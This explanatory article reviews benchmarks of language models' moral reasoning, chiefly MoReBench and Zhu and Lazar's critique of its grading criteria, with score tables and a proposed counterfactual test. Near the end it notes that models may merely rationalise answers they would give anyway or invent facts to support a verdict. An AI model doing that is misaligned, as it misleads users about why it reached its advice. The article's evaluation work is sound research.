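- suggests a cheaper alternative (2)
- advises the lender to hide the fees (−3)

An answer that meets the first, misses the second and avoids the third earns 6 of the 8 points and scores 75. An empty answer would score 37.5 because it also avoids the third.

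A language model, GPT-oss-120b, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. When its grades were compared with those of human graders, its F1 score was 76 out of 100 in the worst of five categories, so individual grades are often wrong. To check whether the criteria favoured one verdict, experts wrote strong essays for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of essays had nearly the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55.

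The main results come from the models' *thinking traces*, the text they produce before their final answer. These are the percentages of criteria they satisfied:

| Model | Identifies what matters | Weighs it logically | Helps with the decision | Avoids harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
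| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that models are good at avoiding harm but poor at weighing considerations against one another. In one dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify the risk that chess students who rely too heavily on an AI tutor might soon play worse in tournaments. Skill in mathematics, programming or general reasoning did not predict the models' scores. When told which ethical theory to apply, the models averaged about 65 percent for utilitarianism and for Kant's ethics of duty, but 58 percent for virtue ethics.

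The high scores for avoiding harm are less impressive than they look, since a trace with no recommendations can't contain a harmful one. Small models often beat larger ones from the same family, perhaps because they wrote longer traces that covered more of the criteria. For closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the traces are usually summaries of the model's thinking.

A good score is evidence that a model can state relevant considerations and relate them to the case. But the model may only be justifying an answer it would have given anyway, as some guard models seemed to do.

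### Did the models fail, or the criteria?

Zhu and Lazar argue that the *MoReBench* scores understate what models can do. In the paper, published in June 2026, they gave models the task that the human experts had been given, which was to write grading criteria for a dilemma. They then measured how much of the human criteria the models' lists covered in 100 cases:

| Model | Covered by its list of criteria | Covered by its ordinary answer |
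|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models could evidently recognize many considerations that they left out of their answers. Zhu and Lazar think this is often reasonable, since a good analysis follows one line of argument and doesn't list everything that might matter.

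They also found faults in the human criteria. Some combined several demands, such as that a solution be both "suitable and humane". When a human criterion and a model's criterion made a similar point, the same answers met the human version 81.4 percent of the time and the model's version 89.4 percent. The experts were instructed to write criteria that most good answers would meet. GPT-5.4 judged that 44 percent failed this requirement and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the rewritten criteria, the average score of 13 models on the 500 public dilemmas rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

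This is good evidence that the original scores depended heavily on how the criteria were written, but weaker evidence that the models reason well, because less specific criteria will raise the score of almost any answer, even a poor one. After the rewrite, all 13 models scored between 84 and 92, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, just below GPT-5.4 at 89.9. Small models may really be that good at this task, as Zhu and Lazar suggest, or the new criteria may be too lenient to separate good answers from mediocre ones. Chiu and colleagues had experts write weak, medium and strong essays for 30 cases, and the three levels received significantly different scores under the original criteria. Grading the same essays with the rewritten criteria would show whether the scores still differ by level.

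The coverage figures have a similar weakness. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered more of the human criteria than Gemini 2.5 Pro. It may have understood the dilemmas, or it may have listed points that apply to nearly any dilemma, such as considering everyone affected, which might also match many of the criteria. A tester could check by comparing each model's list with the human criteria for a different dilemma. If coverage stayed high, the lists would be mostly generic.

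In 100 cases where many human points seemed to be unique, points found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the human lists by 2.26 to 1. Most of the difference came from advice on how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. The counts were about equal for consequences, harms and benefits, with 878 points found only in the models' lists and 917 only in the human lists. Zhu and Lazar accept that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

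Both papers also lack a proper human baseline. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is better or worse than a person's. The experts' strong essays give a rough idea of how people would score. If their averages of 0.53 and 0.55 are on a scale from 0 to 1, the experts satisfied only about half of the weighted criteria, less than the models in the 2026 study. But the formula printed in *MoReBench* can also be read as giving scores from −1 to 1, in which case 0.53 would mean about 77 percent. The essays were also only about 500 words long, which limited how many criteria they could meet.

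Scores also depend on which text the grader reads. Gemini 2.5 Pro had some of the lowest scores when Chiu and colleagues graded summaries of its thinking, but it came first of the 13 models, with 75.1 on the original criteria, when Zhu and Lazar graded its answers.

### Competence and imitation

Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which means giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which requires responding to moral reasons. Their 2026 *Nature* article, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which Zhu and Lazar discuss, argues that current tests measure at most performance, because a model that had learned to imitate thoughtful people could give the same excellent answers.

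The evidence on performance is mixed. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025) in which a language model rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. Kilov and colleagues (2025) found that graders judged models to be at or above human level under favourable conditions, but that irrelevant factors could shift the models' judgments in indefensible ways. In tests with first-person videos, models that process images were far worse than people at identifying which norms applied.

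Zhu and Lazar think the sceptics have overstated the failures, but they don't claim to have shown that models are competent. Their dilemmas already state most of the relevant facts, so a model could do well on them and still fail when it has to identify the relevant facts itself. They also concede that grading by criteria can't show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given. For future tests, they recommend giving people and models the same task and accepting more than one reasonable line of argument.

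A tester can combine the methods above to check whether a model's recommendation depends on the reasons it gives. Suppose the model calls the expensive loan exploitative because the worker faces eviction and has no other offer. The tester removes those two facts, changes nothing else and asks again in a new conversation. If the model still calls the loan exploitative for the same reason, it has invented a fact. If it keeps the verdict but now objects to the interest rate, the loan may have been wrong on both grounds, and the tester should lower the rate as well.

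If the verdict changes each time as it should, the stated reasons probably do affect it. A very good imitator could also pass, because it may have learned which facts usually go with which verdicts. The tester can make this less likely by using unfamiliar combinations of facts, but has to stop where people no longer agree on the right answer.
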